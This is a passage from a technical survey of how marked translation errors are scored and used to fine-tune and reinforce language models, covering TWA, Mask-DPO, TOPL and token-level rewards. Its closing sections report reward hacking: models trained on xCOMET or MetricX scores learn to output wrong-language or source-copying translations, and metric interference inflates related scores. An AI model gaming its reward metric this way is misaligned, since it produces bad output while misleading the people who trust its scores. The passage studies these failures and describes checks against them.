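To calculate precision and recall for whole spans, researchers need a rule for when two spans match. Suppose a human marks "ten drops" in "The patient should take ten drops with food every morning". Perrella and colleagues compare three rules. Exact matching requires the same first and last character. Loose matching accepts any overlap, even of one character. Partial-credit matching also accepts any overlap, but it sets precision to the share of the automatic span that overlaps and recall to the share of the human span that overlaps. The F1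 for this one error would be:

| Automatic mark | Exact | Loose | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ten drops" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "ten" | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "take ten drops with food" | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| the whole sentence | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

Loose matching can't distinguish a precise annotator from one that marks everything. Perrella and colleagues showed this by extending the spans from four language models by more and more characters on each side. The marks became less precise, but their F1 under loose matching rose.

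Perrella and colleagues found a similar problem with averaging. When F1 is calculated for each translation and then averaged, an annotator scores 1 whenever it marks nothing in a translation with no errors. Between 19% and 77% of the translations in the MQM test sets have no marked errors, so an annotator can raise its average by marking less. When they deleted marks at random, the average rose. Pooling all the spans before calculating F1 removed the effect.

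Both choices change the ranking drastically. Perrella and colleagues ranked 13 annotators on WMT25's MQM data. With partial credit, the system AutoLQA41 came first when they averaged by translation and last when they pooled the spans, where its recall was under 6%. With pooled spans, xCOMET-XXL, the largest version of xCOMET, was 11th under exact matching and 3rd under loose matching.

Perrella and colleagues recommend partial credit with pooled spans, and WMT26 made this its main measure for error detection. WMT26 also weights a minor error at a quarter of a major one and reduces the credit when the severities differ.

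The measure used in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) counts characters, so a long span affects the result more than a short one. Perrella and colleagues object that the severity of an MQM error doesn't depend on its length. The objection is weaker when the marks are used for training, because a long false mark affects more of the text than a short one if the reward scheme gives every token in a span the full penalty.

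### Current models against people

By 2026 the best models were about as good as experts at finding errors, though not at marking their boundaries. The Yandex team in *Beyond Prompts* used two experts' marks as references and compared a third expert and several models with them. These are the results with loose matching and pooled spans, in percent:

| Annotator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
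| Third expert | 44.3 | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2 | 51.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2 | 45.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.9 | 47.8 | 47.3 |
| All three models, merged by Claude | 45.8 | 60.3 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.4 with the GEMBA-MQM prompt | 43.0 | 24.6 | 31.3 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 36.4 | 18.3 | 24.3 |

With the team's own prompt, which has short instructions and two carefully chosen examples, GPT-5.4 found about twice as many of the errors the experts had marked as it did with the GEMBA-MQM prompt. On WMT's 2023 MQM data, GPT-5.4 with the team's prompt scored 39.2 for English–German and 50.0 for Chinese–English, compared with 35.7 and 42.9 for a second human annotator.

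Partial credit reverses the main result, putting all three single models below the third expert. The expert loses about 5 points each of precision and recall, which leaves an F1 of about 40. The models lose only about 2 points of recall but 14 to 20 points of precision, because they find the errors but mark too much of the surrounding text. The team also had GPT-5.4 judge whether two marks described the same error, regardless of their boundaries. The expert then scored 53.1 and the single models between 51.7 and 54.1, although some of the marks GPT-5.4 judged were its own.

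For the older models that Perrella and colleagues tested, the gap with human annotators depends on the language pair. With partial credit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 31 and 32 on two English–German test sets, where the annotators scored between 37 and 44. On Chinese–English, it scored 40 and the annotators scored 40 and 42.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested error marking in nine target languages, including smaller ones such as Estonian and Slovene. GPT-5.2 had a character-level F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.28 for Mistral-Large and 0.26 for xCOMET-XXL. When the researchers matched whole spans instead, xCOMET-XXL scored higher than Mistral-Large. Each language had only one human annotator, so it isn't clear how well a second person would have done.

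### What wrong marks do to training

A false mark penalises a correct word, and a missed error gets the same reward as correct text. Under Ramos and colleagues' severity map, for example, a word with an unmarked major error gets a reward of 8 instead of 2.

Even so, marks with a low F1 can be useful for training, because most words in a translation are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 words are wrong, and an annotator marks single words with a recall of 50% and a precision of 45%, roughly the level of the experts above. The annotator marks 25 of the wrong words and about 31 of the 950 correct ones, so a wrong word has a 50% chance of a penalty and a correct word has a chance of about 3%. If every penalty is 5 points, the average penalty is 2.5 points for a wrong word and 0.16 for a correct one. With enough examples, the model can still learn which words to avoid.

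This calculation assumes that the false marks fall at random. If an annotator always marks the same legitimate regional word, more data strengthens the model's tendency to avoid it. Over-long spans are another regular mistake. An annotator that marks all of "take ten drops with food" when only the dose is wrong also penalises three correct words.

Errors in the source text can also cause systematic false marks. Thellmann and colleagues describe an English exam question with "terrestrial plants" where it should have "terrestrial planets". The German translation keeps the mistake ("terrestrische Pflanzen"), and an annotator may mark it as a translation error. Among the marks they could check, 6% of GPT-5.2's, 8% of the human annotators' and 14% of Mistral-Large's overlapped with oddities that came from the source. Penalising such words trains a model to correct the source instead of translating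 it.

Some of these mistakes don't change the total score. Suppose an annotator marks "every morning" as a major error and overlooks "ten drops". The total penalty is still 5, so a reward based on the score is correct, but token-level rewards penalise the wrong words. Perrella and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why automatic evaluators match or beat people at scoring translations in the same test sets, even though people are still better at marking spans. The score is only correct if the mistakes offset each other. If the annotator marks "every morning" in a perfect translation, the score falls by 5, and standard GRPO then lowers the advantage of every word. Missing half of the errors in every translation may do less harm, because GRPO compares each output with its group, and all the scores in the group are too high.

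Developers can try to improve the marks by using several models. In *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), which covers translation into and out of dialectal Arabic, agreement between models was only a weak sign that a mark was right. It separated real errors from false ones with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement also can't recover an error that every model missed. Merging the marks of different models can help more than keeping only the shared ones. In the Yandex study, merging raised recall from 51.5% for GPT-5.4 alone to 60.3%, with almost no loss of precision.

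The quality of human marks matters even when a model sees only a few of them. The Yandex team gave GPT-5.2 different sets of worked examples. Its F1 was 39.3 with no examples, 37.0 with examples from WMT's ESA data, and 44.8 with two examples that several experts had agreed on, chosen to cover many kinds of error. This experiment tested prompting, so it doesn't show how much noisy marks would harm a model trained on thousands of them.

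Wang and colleagues tested how the choice of annotator affects a trained model, though the model was the scorer COMET, not a translator. They trained one version on scores computed from GPT-4o's marks and another on scores computed from human marks, then compared both versions' scores with human scores on new translations. The GPT-4o version had a higher Pearson correlation with the human scores for Chinese–English (0.513 against 0.470) but a lower one for English–German (0.447 against 0.503). Its rank correlation was lower for both pairs. They trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

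The results also depended on translation quality. On the worst translations, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the test data, the version trained on GPT-4o's marks did better on every measure for both language pairs. On the best translations, its correlation with human scores was slightly negative (−0.157 and −0.135), so it tended to give higher scores to translations that people rated lower.

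## How is a model fine-tuned directly on text with marked errors?

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an example, including the wrong ones. If an annotator has marked the errors, a developer can change the loss at those positions and train on the flawed text directly, without a reward model or new text from the model. The developer can leave a marked word out of the loss or train against it. How to treat the correct words around it is less clear, and researchers have tried several rules.

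### Copying only the correct parts

Many people who use a translation system can't translate, but they can see when part of a sentence reads well. Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, proposed asking such users to highlight the correct chunks of a translation. Each word gets a weight $w_t$ of 1 if it is highlighted and 0 if it isn't, and the loss is

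$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training therefore neither encourages nor discourages an unhighlighted word, but the word stays in the context the model uses to predict later words.

The team, at eBay, had no human highlights and simulated them. They took a model trained on general text, had it translate text from a new domain, and highlighted the longest string of words that each translation shared with a human reference translation. The model then continued training on its own translations. The table gives BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation (higher is better):

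| Continued training | German–English | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| All words of its own translations | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| One weight per sentence (best version) | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| Highlighted chunks | 32.3 | 38.8 |

Almost half of the English–Spanish gain required no feedback. Chunk-level feedback still improved on the best sentence-level weights by 2.6 points for English–Spanish and 0.7 for German–English. However, both signals came from reference translations, and the chunks contained far more information about the reference than one weight per sentence could. Real users have no reference, so their highlights would probably help less.

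For example, the starting model had trouble with the German word "vorüber" ("over"). In nine training sentences where the reference had "over", it got the word right three times, and the highlights reinforced those three. Afterwards it correctly translated "Die Krise ist vorüber" as "The crisis is over", while the model trained without feedback wrote "The crisis is above all". The highlights could not have reinforced "over" if the starting model had never produced it.

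The researchers also deliberately damaged the highlights. Leaving out a quarter of the highlighted words hardly changed BLEU (32.2 and 38.9). When a quarter of the highlighted words were actually wrong, BLEU fell to 31.5 and 37.2, and when half were wrong, the feedback was useless.

With MQM data, annotators instead mark the errors, and every unmarked word counts as correct. An overlooked error therefore gets full positive weight, which was the harmful kind of mistake in this experiment. The damage is limited in a good translation. If 50 of 1,000 words are wrong and a hasty annotator finds only 6 of them, the other 44 make up about 4% of the words treated as correct. The mildest version that Petrushkov and colleagues tested had 10% wrong words and lowered scores by 0.3 and 0.7 points.

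### Marking errors or correcting them

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, collected error markings from people instead of simulating them. Ten participants, most of them translation students, worked on machine translations of TED talks from English into German. They marked the incorrect words in some sentences and corrected others by post-editing.

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, and it changed more than the errors. Participants changed more than twice as many words when correcting as they flagged when marking, and they left only 0.3% of sentences uncorrected, compared with 26% unmarked. In one translation of "It was a thick forest", an editor rightly replaced "dicker" (thick in the sense of fat) with "dichten" (dense), but also changed "Es war" ("It was"), which was already correct, to "Es handelte sich um". A model trained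 on such corrections learns the editor's stylistic preferences as well as the right words.

Marking had drawbacks too. The participants couldn't mark omissions or wrong word order, and they agreed less about how much of a sentence was wrong when they marked errors than when they corrected them. Agreement was 0.20 for markings and 0.54 for corrections, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

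To train on the markings, Kreutzer and colleagues used the same weighted loss as Petrushkov and colleagues but set the weight to 0.5 for unmarked words and −0.5 for marked ones, so that training actively lowers the probability of an error. About 1,040 annotated sentences of each kind gave these results. TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, so lower is better:

| Training signal | BLEU | TER |
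|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 58.6 |
| Corrections | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| Corrections, one fifth of the data | 24.1 | 57.9 |
| Markings, weights 1 and 0 | 24.4 | 57.5 |
| Markings, weights 0.5 and −0.5 | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| Random markings | 24.1 | 58.1 |
| One weight per sentence, from the markings | 24.5 | 57.6 |

All the markings take about as much work as a fifth of the corrections, so for the same effort the markings did better. They were also clearly better than random markings. But giving every word in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words marked, lost only 0.1 BLEU. In this experiment, knowing which words were wrong added almost nothing to knowing how much of the sentence was wrong, possibly because the data set was small and the participants agreed so little.

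Three bilingual raters then compared 120 translations from each trained model with the starting model's. They preferred the model trained on markings in 43% of cases and the starting model in 36%. When they judged the model trained on corrections, they preferred it in 49% of cases and the starting model in 35%.

### Where the lost probability goes

A negative weight is a crude way to discourage a word. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If a wrong token has probability $p$ and weight $-w$, each training step pushes its logit down in proportion to $w(1-p)$. The push gets stronger as the token becomes less likely, and the loss can fall without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Training can keep lowering the probability of a word that the model would almost never write, and make the model worse at everything else.

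Unlikelihood training avoids this by minimising $-w \log(1-p)$. The push on the logit is then

$$\frac{w}{1-p} \cdot p\,(1-p) = w\,p$$

which fades as the token becomes unlikely. For a token with a probability of 1% and a weight of 1, the negative weight pushes with a strength of 0.99 and unlikelihood with 0.01.

Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, object that neither loss specifies which tokens should receive the probability taken from the marked error. Either loss is minimized if the model puts all its probability on one nonsense token at that position. Training on the correct words elsewhere in the text discourages this only indirectly.

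Their method, Targeted Negative Training, trains the model toward a target distribution made by taking the original model's probabilities for the next token, setting the marked token's probability to zero and scaling up the rest so that they add up to 1. In the earlier example, the model gave "ten" a probability of 60%, "three" 30% and "two" 10%. With "ten" marked, the target is 75% for "three" and 25% for "two". At unmarked positions, the target is the original model's own distribution, so that training removes the error and changes as little else as possible.

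The researchers tested Targeted Negative Training on T5, a small model with 220 million parameters, using automatic detectors to mark hallucinations in news summaries and toxic words in replies to online comments. They compared settings that cut the unwanted text by at least 75%. In the summaries, training with negative weights raised the number of repeated words from 76 to 1,297. Unlikelihood training raised it only to 127 but added a stray "??" 324 times, which the original model never did. Only one version of Targeted Negative Training reached the 75% cut, and it produced 99 repeated words and a stray "??" 67 times.

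The difference was larger for toxicity. Unlikelihood produced 1,122 stray question marks, while the new method produced between one and three. The new method's outputs also stayed closer to the original outputs, with a BLEU overlap of up to 61, against 37 for unlikelihood. But on a larger model with a billion parameters, the new method couldn't remove much more than half of the hallucinations. The older losses removed more but made the text visibly worse. The new method also needs a copy of the original model in memory during training.

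### Training with Annotations

Zhang and colleagues, in the work on others' mistakes mentioned earlier, apply unlikelihood to MQM error spans. Their method is called Training with Annotations (TWA), and it treats each output in three parts:

- Correct tokens before the first error get the ordinary fine-tuning loss.
- Each error span gets an unlikelihood loss, multiplied by the weight for its severity. The weights are WMT's, except that a non-translation gets 5 instead of 25.
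- Correct tokens after the first error get no loss.

If $t_1$ is the position of the first error and $w_s$ the weight of span $s$, the loss for one output has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TWA}} = -\sum_{t < t_1} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{s} w_s \log\Big(1 - \prod_{t \in s} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

The product of the token probabilities in a span is the probability that the model writes the whole span, given the text before it. Training lowers that probability without requiring every token in the span to become unlikely.

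Take a major error of two tokens, "ten drops", and suppose the model gives "ten" a probability of 0.5 and then "drops" a probability of 0.9. The span has a probability of $P = 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, and its loss is $-5 \ln 0.55 \approx 2.99$. The downward push on the logit of a token with probability $p_i$ is

$$w \cdot \frac{P}{1-P} \cdot (1 - p_i)$$

which works out as follows, next to unlikelihood applied to each token separately:

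| Token | Probability | Push from the span loss | Push token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ten" | 0.5 | 5 × 0.818 × 0.5 ≈ 2.05 | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 |
| "drops" | 0.9 | 5 × 0.818 × 0.1 ≈ 0.41 | 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 |

Token-by-token training penalises the most probable token in an error most heavily. This is often the wrong token to penalise, because a token may be probable only because of the one before it. Zhang and colleagues use the example of "disguise", split into the tokens "dis" and "guise". If "disguise" is the wrong word, the mistake was choosing "dis", since "guise" is the correct way to finish the word. Penalising "guise" heavily would teach the model to misspell "disguise" where it is the right word. The span loss puts most of the penalty on "dis", where the model had real alternatives.

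The same property should reduce the effect of over-long marks, which current automatic annotators often produce. If an annotator marks "take ten" and the model was almost certain of "take", the update mostly affects "ten". But within a span, the size of each token's update depends on the model's uncertainty rather than on whether the token is wrong, so a correct but unusual word can receive most of the update.

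The span-level loss also penalizes long spans very weakly. If a span has ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, its probability is about 0.11, and the loss lowers each logit by only 0.12, compared with 4 under the token-by-token loss. Schemes that give every token the full penalty penalize long spans too strongly.

Unlikelihood also suits this data because the marked translations come from systems that entered WMT, not from the model being trained, and it corrects the model only for mistakes it shares with those systems. If the model would almost never make a marked mistake, $P$ is close to zero, so the loss barely changes the model.

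### Correct words after an error

The third rule, no loss after the first error, is the most debatable. In "The patient should take ten drops with food every morning", TWA trains the model to copy the first four words and ignores the last four. Those last four are correct, but they follow a wrong dose, and a model that no longer writes the wrong dose won't have to continue from it. The drawback is that the rule discards data. In "The pacient should takes two tablet with foods every mornings", the first error is the second word, so the model learns to copy only "The".

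Earlier methods use the later text, as this comparison shows:

| Method | Marked words | Correct words before the first error | Correct words after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrushkov and colleagues | Ignore | Copy | Copy |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Push down | Copy | Copy |
| Targeted Negative Training | Remove from the original distribution | Keep the original distribution | Keep the original distribution |
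| TWA | Push down as a span, by severity | Copy | Ignore |

Some evidence supports keeping the text after an error. Petrushkov and colleagues replaced all the unhighlighted words with random ones and saw only a small drop in quality, so correct chunks can be useful even when surrounded by random words. In early tests of Targeted Negative Training, including the positions after an error helped keep the model close to its original behaviour. However, that method's loss only keeps the model's predictions at those positions close to the original ones, while TWA would train the model to copy the text there.

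The best rule may depend on the kind of text. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) covers models that answer a question and then check their own answer, so later text can correct earlier text. One of its training schemes trains only on the text after the last hallucinated stage, which is nearly the reverse of TWA.

### How well TWA works

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a translation model with 602 million parameters on about 28,000 and 31,000 annotated outputs for their two language pairs, English–German and Chinese–English. They measured quality with automatic metrics, including MetricX, which predicts an MQM-like penalty, so lower is better. These are English–German results from the 2024 preprint:

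| Training data | Method | MetricX error |
|---|---|---|
| Contest translations only | Plain fine-tuning | 3.573 |
| | DPO | 3.792 |
| | TWA | 2.944 |
| Contest translations and human references | Fine-tuning on error-free outputs | 2.950 |
| | TWA | 2.882 |

Zhang and colleagues published the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, and still report in that version that TWA beats both filtered fine-tuning and DPO on the two language pairs.

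With contest translations only, TWA beat plain fine-tuning by 0.63 points, or a little over half a minor error per segment. Plain fine-tuning is a weak baseline, however, because it trains the model to copy every marked error. Filtering out flawed translations also avoids this, and it needs only a yes-or-no label for each output. When human references were available, the filter came within 0.07 points of TWA, so most of the benefit in that setting came from having good text to copy, and knowing the exact position of each error added little. TWA should be more useful where clean text is scarce, because it can learn from the first half of a flawed translation that a filter would discard.

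MetricX was trained on MQM annotations, so it may reflect some of the same annotator habits as the data that TWA trains on. A lead of 0.07 is too small to be convincing without human judgements, but the lead of 0.63 is more likely to be real.

DPO did worse than plain fine-tuning even though it used information about which translations were better. One likely reason is that it treats each translation as a whole. If the worse translation has one wrong word in twenty, DPO also lowers the probability of the nineteen correct ones. Unlikelihood training also pushes less on tokens that are already improbable, whereas DPO's push on a token in the worse translation is proportional to $1-p$, as with a negative weight, and weakens only once the model separates the two translations widely enough. This could matter a good deal when other systems wrote the translations, since the model may find many of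 their tokens improbable.

### Masking sentences in preference learning

DPO can use marked errors if the loss leaves out errors in the preferred output and correct text in the rejected one. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for factual errors, sentence by sentence. A model writes several answers to a question, and an automatic annotator, ANAH-v2, labels each sentence as correct or hallucinated. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences become the preferred and rejected outputs in a pair.

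Suppose the better answer has two correct sentences and one false one, and the worse answer has one correct sentence and two false ones. Ordinary DPO raises the probability of all three sentences in the better answer and lowers all three in the worse one. It therefore promotes one false sentence and suppresses one true one. Mask-DPO removes those two from the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{\substack{\text{correct sentences}\\ s \,\in\, y^+}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)} \;-\; \beta \sum_{\substack{\text{false sentences}\\ s \,\in\, y^-}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}\Big)$$

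Each probability is conditional on the question and the preceding sentences, including the masked ones.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with and without the mask on about 8,000 questions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the sentence labels. On 177 new questions, the share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% before training to 68.4% with ordinary DPO and 77.5% with the mask. ANAH-v2, which had also labelled the training data, judged the sentences. FactScore, a separate evaluator that counts individual facts, gave 19.4% before training, 23.4% with DPO and 25.6% with the mask. By either measure, ordinary DPO produced about two thirds of the total gain and the mask added the rest.

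The model also stated fewer facts. On a separate test with biographies, the average number of false facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, and the number of correct facts fell from 16.8 to 12.2. Its FactScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, but FactScore doesn't show the loss of correct information because it measures only the percentage of facts that are correct.

When a different model wrote the answers for the training pairs, the score reached only 59.4% instead of 77.5%, which fits the poor result for DPO on other systems' translations. With only a third of the questions, training on one question from every topic gave a score of 69.0%, compared with 65.0% for three questions from each of a third of the topics. It is therefore probably better to spread an annotation budget across many topics.

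### Token labels and whole-output labels on the same data

Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these comparisons in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*. Their own method, TOPL, takes summaries with inserted factual errors and trains the model to classify each token as faithful or not. It is unusual because it never trains the model to write. The training changes only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Afterwards, the researchers remove the classifier, keep the adapter and let the model write as usual.

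Huang and colleagues suggest that this improves the writing because the adapter learns to detect when the model's internal state is likely to produce an unfaithful token and shifts the state away from it. In support, they found that the adapter separated faithful from unfaithful tokens better than adapters trained with other methods, and that strengthening or weakening the shift changed how factual the summaries were.

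For a whole-output comparison, they trained an otherwise similar classifier with one label per summary, which records only whether the summary contains inserted errors. The table gives average factuality on 11 summarisation data sets that weren't used in training, as judged by an automatic fact-checker on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPL, one label per token | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.840 |
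| Same idea, one label per summary | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.816 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.822 |
| DPO | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.812 |
| Token-by-token unlikelihood | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.830 |

The classifier trained on token labels beat the one trained on summary labels on all three models, by 0.02 to 0.05. This is better evidence for the value of error positions than the TWA results, because the two classifiers differ mainly in how detailed their labels are. But token labels didn't guarantee a good result. Unlikelihood, which also used them, was the best method on Llama but did worse than the summary-label classifier on Qwen. On new summaries from the training data set, DPO beat TOPL on Gemma by 0.848 to 0.812.

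The inserted errors also make the task easier than real annotation would, because their positions are known exactly. When the researchers assigned the token labels at random, Llama and Gemma got much worse. Qwen still improved on its starting model, so some of its gain in the main experiment may not come from the labels.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test on translation, using Qwen3-8B and word-level quality annotations for four language pairs. On text from outside the training set, TOPL scored 0.930 on xCOMET, plain fine-tuning 0.919, and token-by-token unlikelihood 0.897. Heavy penalties on tokens that merely complete a wrong word could partly explain unlikelihood's lower score. They didn't test TWA's span loss, which is meant to prevent such penalties, and the translation experiment didn't include DPO or a whole-output version for comparison.

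## How do marked errors become rewards in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own new outputs, so a second model usually has to mark the errors. The second model's mistakes then affect the training, and they can also distort the evaluation if a similar model judges the result.

### From error spans to token rewards

Ramos and colleagues use the most direct method for translation. Each training step goes like this:

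1. The model translates a source text, sampling one token at a time.
2. xCOMET marks the errors in the translation as minor, major or critical.
3. Their severity map turns each label into a number, from 8 for a correct word down to 1 for a critical error.
4. Every token in a word gets that word's number. xCOMET and the translation model may split words into tokens differently, so the rewards have to follow whole words.
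5. PPO updates the model, using a separate advantage for each token.

Even a critical error gets a positive reward under this map. PPO can still discourage it, because the advantage depends on the value model's prediction. If the value model predicted about 7 points for the next word and the word is a major error with a reward of 2, the total falls about 5 points short, and training makes that word less likely.

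Ramos and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method. In the form they give, it has no expected reward to subtract, so it pushes up every word the model samples, a correct one eight times as hard as a critical error. Errors become rarer only because the words compete for a fixed total probability. On English–French, token-level rewards beat sentence-level ones by less than 0.2 points with REINFORCE and by about 1.1 with PPO. (These are points on COMET22, a learned metric that compares a translation with its source and a reference.)

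### Token-level against sentence-level rewards

The main experiments used three models: NLLB, a dedicated translation model with 1.3 billion parameters; Tower, a 7-billion-parameter language model adapted for translation; and Gemma 2, a general language model with 9 billion. These are the COMET22 scores for English–German on the WMT24 test set:

| Training | NLLB | Tower | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
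| None | 64.30 | 71.80 | 54.84 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.20 | 72.18 | 69.86 |
| One reward: xCOMET's quality score | 65.50 | 72.73 | 70.82 |
| One reward: a score computed from xCOMET's spans | 65.40 | 72.41 | 70.39 |
| Token rewards from xCOMET's spans | 66.43 | 74.66 | 71.12 |
| Token rewards from BLEU | 65.49 | 72.22 | 70.02 |

Token rewards from xCOMET gave the best results for all three models, but their lead over the best sentence-level reward ranged from 1.93 points for Tower to only 0.30 for Gemma. Both kinds of reward also beat CPO, a method related to DPO that trained the models on pairs of translations ranked by xCOMET.

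The BLEU row is a useful control because BLEU also gives each token its own reward, but bases it on word overlap with a reference. For Tower, this did no better than fine-tuning, so detailed feedback from a poor metric helped very little. xCOMET is a better metric, but it took about 390 times as long per token as BLEU.

The two span-based rewards use the same marked errors, but comparing them may not isolate the effect of the level of detail. The sentence-level reward appears to use the standard MQM score, while the token-level reward uses the 8-4-2-1 map. If so, the two rewards also weight the errors differently.

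### How much depends on the severity map

The weights turn out to matter a great deal. Ramos and colleagues trained NLLB on English–French with five maps, all at token level:

| Map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Standard MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Their own, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
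| MQM, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 86.01, and the two sentence-level rewards from xCOMET scored 86.03 and 86.08. Token-level training with the standard MQM weights gave no gain on this language pair, and only one of the five maps did. Choosing the best of five on a test set can exaggerate a result, but the same map also gave gains on the German test sets, so luck is unlikely to explain the gain.

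Ramos and colleagues think that their map works because its values change gradually and that abrupt jumps destabilise training. The poor result for reversed MQM, which drops from 25 to 5 at the first minor error, is consistent with this. But the reversed version of their own map is just as gradual and did no better than fine-tuning. Positive rewards can't be the whole explanation either, because reversed MQM has no negative values and came last by a wide margin.

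A simple further test would be to subtract 8 from every value in the successful map, giving 0, −4, −6 and −7. This would remove the bonus for each extra word but keep the differences between severities. If the gain remained, the differences would be responsible. If not, the model was probably benefiting from the push towards longer output. Outright padding seems unlikely, because BLEU rose from 45.63 to 46.58 with the successful map, and unnecessary words usually lower BLEU.

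Another overlap measure, chrF, which compares short character sequences with the reference, moved the other way. It fell from 67.59 after fine-tuning to 60.07 on English–French, and from 67.69 to 61.17 on French–English. Ramos and colleagues suggest that optimising tokens may have reduced accuracy at the character level. But token rewards from BLEU left chrF at 67.63 on English–French, and chrF hardly changed on the German pairs. All five severity maps also gave a chrF of about 60, even those that barely changed any other metric. A 7-point drop with no fall in BLEU is odd, and a plausible explanation is that the team computed chrF differently for those runs.

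### What human raters found

Two professional translators scored 200 of the English–German translations from the older WMT18 test set on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave NLLB trained with token-level rewards 66.9 and 56.1, an average of 61.5. They gave NLLB trained with sentence-level rewards 66.8 and 57.6, an average of 62.2. Token-level rewards therefore showed no benefit over sentence-level rewards in these ratings. Both versions scored higher than fine-tuning, which averaged about 59.

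The token-level version had scored 1.09 COMET22 points higher on the same test set, which would normally be a large lead. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that a difference of more than one COMET point usually means people will prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time.

The human evaluation of Tower on WMT24 was more favourable. Training with token-level rewards gave an average score of 82.6, 2.3 points higher than with sentence-level rewards, and the gains were clearest on long texts. This pattern follows from the noise argument, because a single score is a vaguer signal for a longer output. However, the sample had equal numbers of texts from four length bands, so the average gain would be smaller on mostly short texts.

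BLEU scores matched the raters' judgments both times. Token-level rewards gave a slightly lower BLEU score than sentence-level rewards on WMT18 (42.63 against 43.09) and a higher one for Tower on WMT24 (46.92 against 45.59). BLEU is usually a much cruder measure of translation quality than COMET22, but it has nothing in common with xCOMET's training.

### Judging a model with a relative of its reward

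COMET22 and xCOMET come from the same family of metrics and learned from similar human ratings. If xCOMET overrates a certain kind of translation, COMET22 may overrate it too. A model can then learn to produce more of it and score higher on both.

Pombal and colleagues measured this effect, which they call metric interference, by using a metric to choose the best of 20 candidate translations. For English–Chinese, choosing with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38, but BLEURT, another learned metric, fell from 72.89 to 72.55, and chrF fell from 43.23 to 39.75. Choosing with BLEURT also distorted COMET scores, which tended to be higher than before for translations with the same chrF. Switching to a related metric for the final evaluation is therefore only a partial safeguard.

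Choosing translations with a metric can distort its scores even when the metric marks errors. When InstructScore chose the Chinese–English translations, its own average improved from −6.07 to −4.86 while COMET fell from 81.58 to 81.00. Pombal and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and they expect weaker distortion when a metric influences only the model's weights. They also propose a correction that uses the scores of several other metrics to predict what the compromised metric would otherwise have given. On WMT24 data, the correction ranked translations more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs.

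Reinforcement learning can produce cruder failures. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) gives examples for an English sentence about gymnastics that a model should translate into Chinese. xCOMET gave a Korean translation 97.90 out of 100. MetricX gave a penalty of only 3.08 out of 25 to an English paraphrase, and 2.05 to a Chinese version with an invented clause saying that athletes don't have to worry about safety. A model trained on such scores can learn to make these errors, and in some language pairs the paper's model learned to repeat the source sentence.

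Their remedy is to check for the known failures separately. A translation in the wrong language gets a reward of −25. Any other translation gets its negated MetricX penalty plus 20 times a word-alignment score, which falls if the translation leaves out source words or adds words with no counterpart in the source. Error spans from the same metrics would probably need similar checks, since a model that doesn't detect the wrong language is unlikely to mark it as an error.

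Some competition entries have the same problem. Kocmi and colleagues found that some WMT25 teams had used GEMBA-ESA as their reward model when it was also one of the metrics used for the automatic ranking.

The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google adapted Gemma 3 for translation with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, MetricX scores the whole translation, and a version of AutoMQM marks error spans, which the team converts into token rewards with the standard MQM weights. A second judge marks spans that sound unnatural. The team adds the token-level advantages to the sequence-level ones. If the whole translation has an advantage of +1 and an error mark adds −5 to a word, that word gets −4 and the unmarked words keep +1. The team then normalises the combined advantages across the batch.

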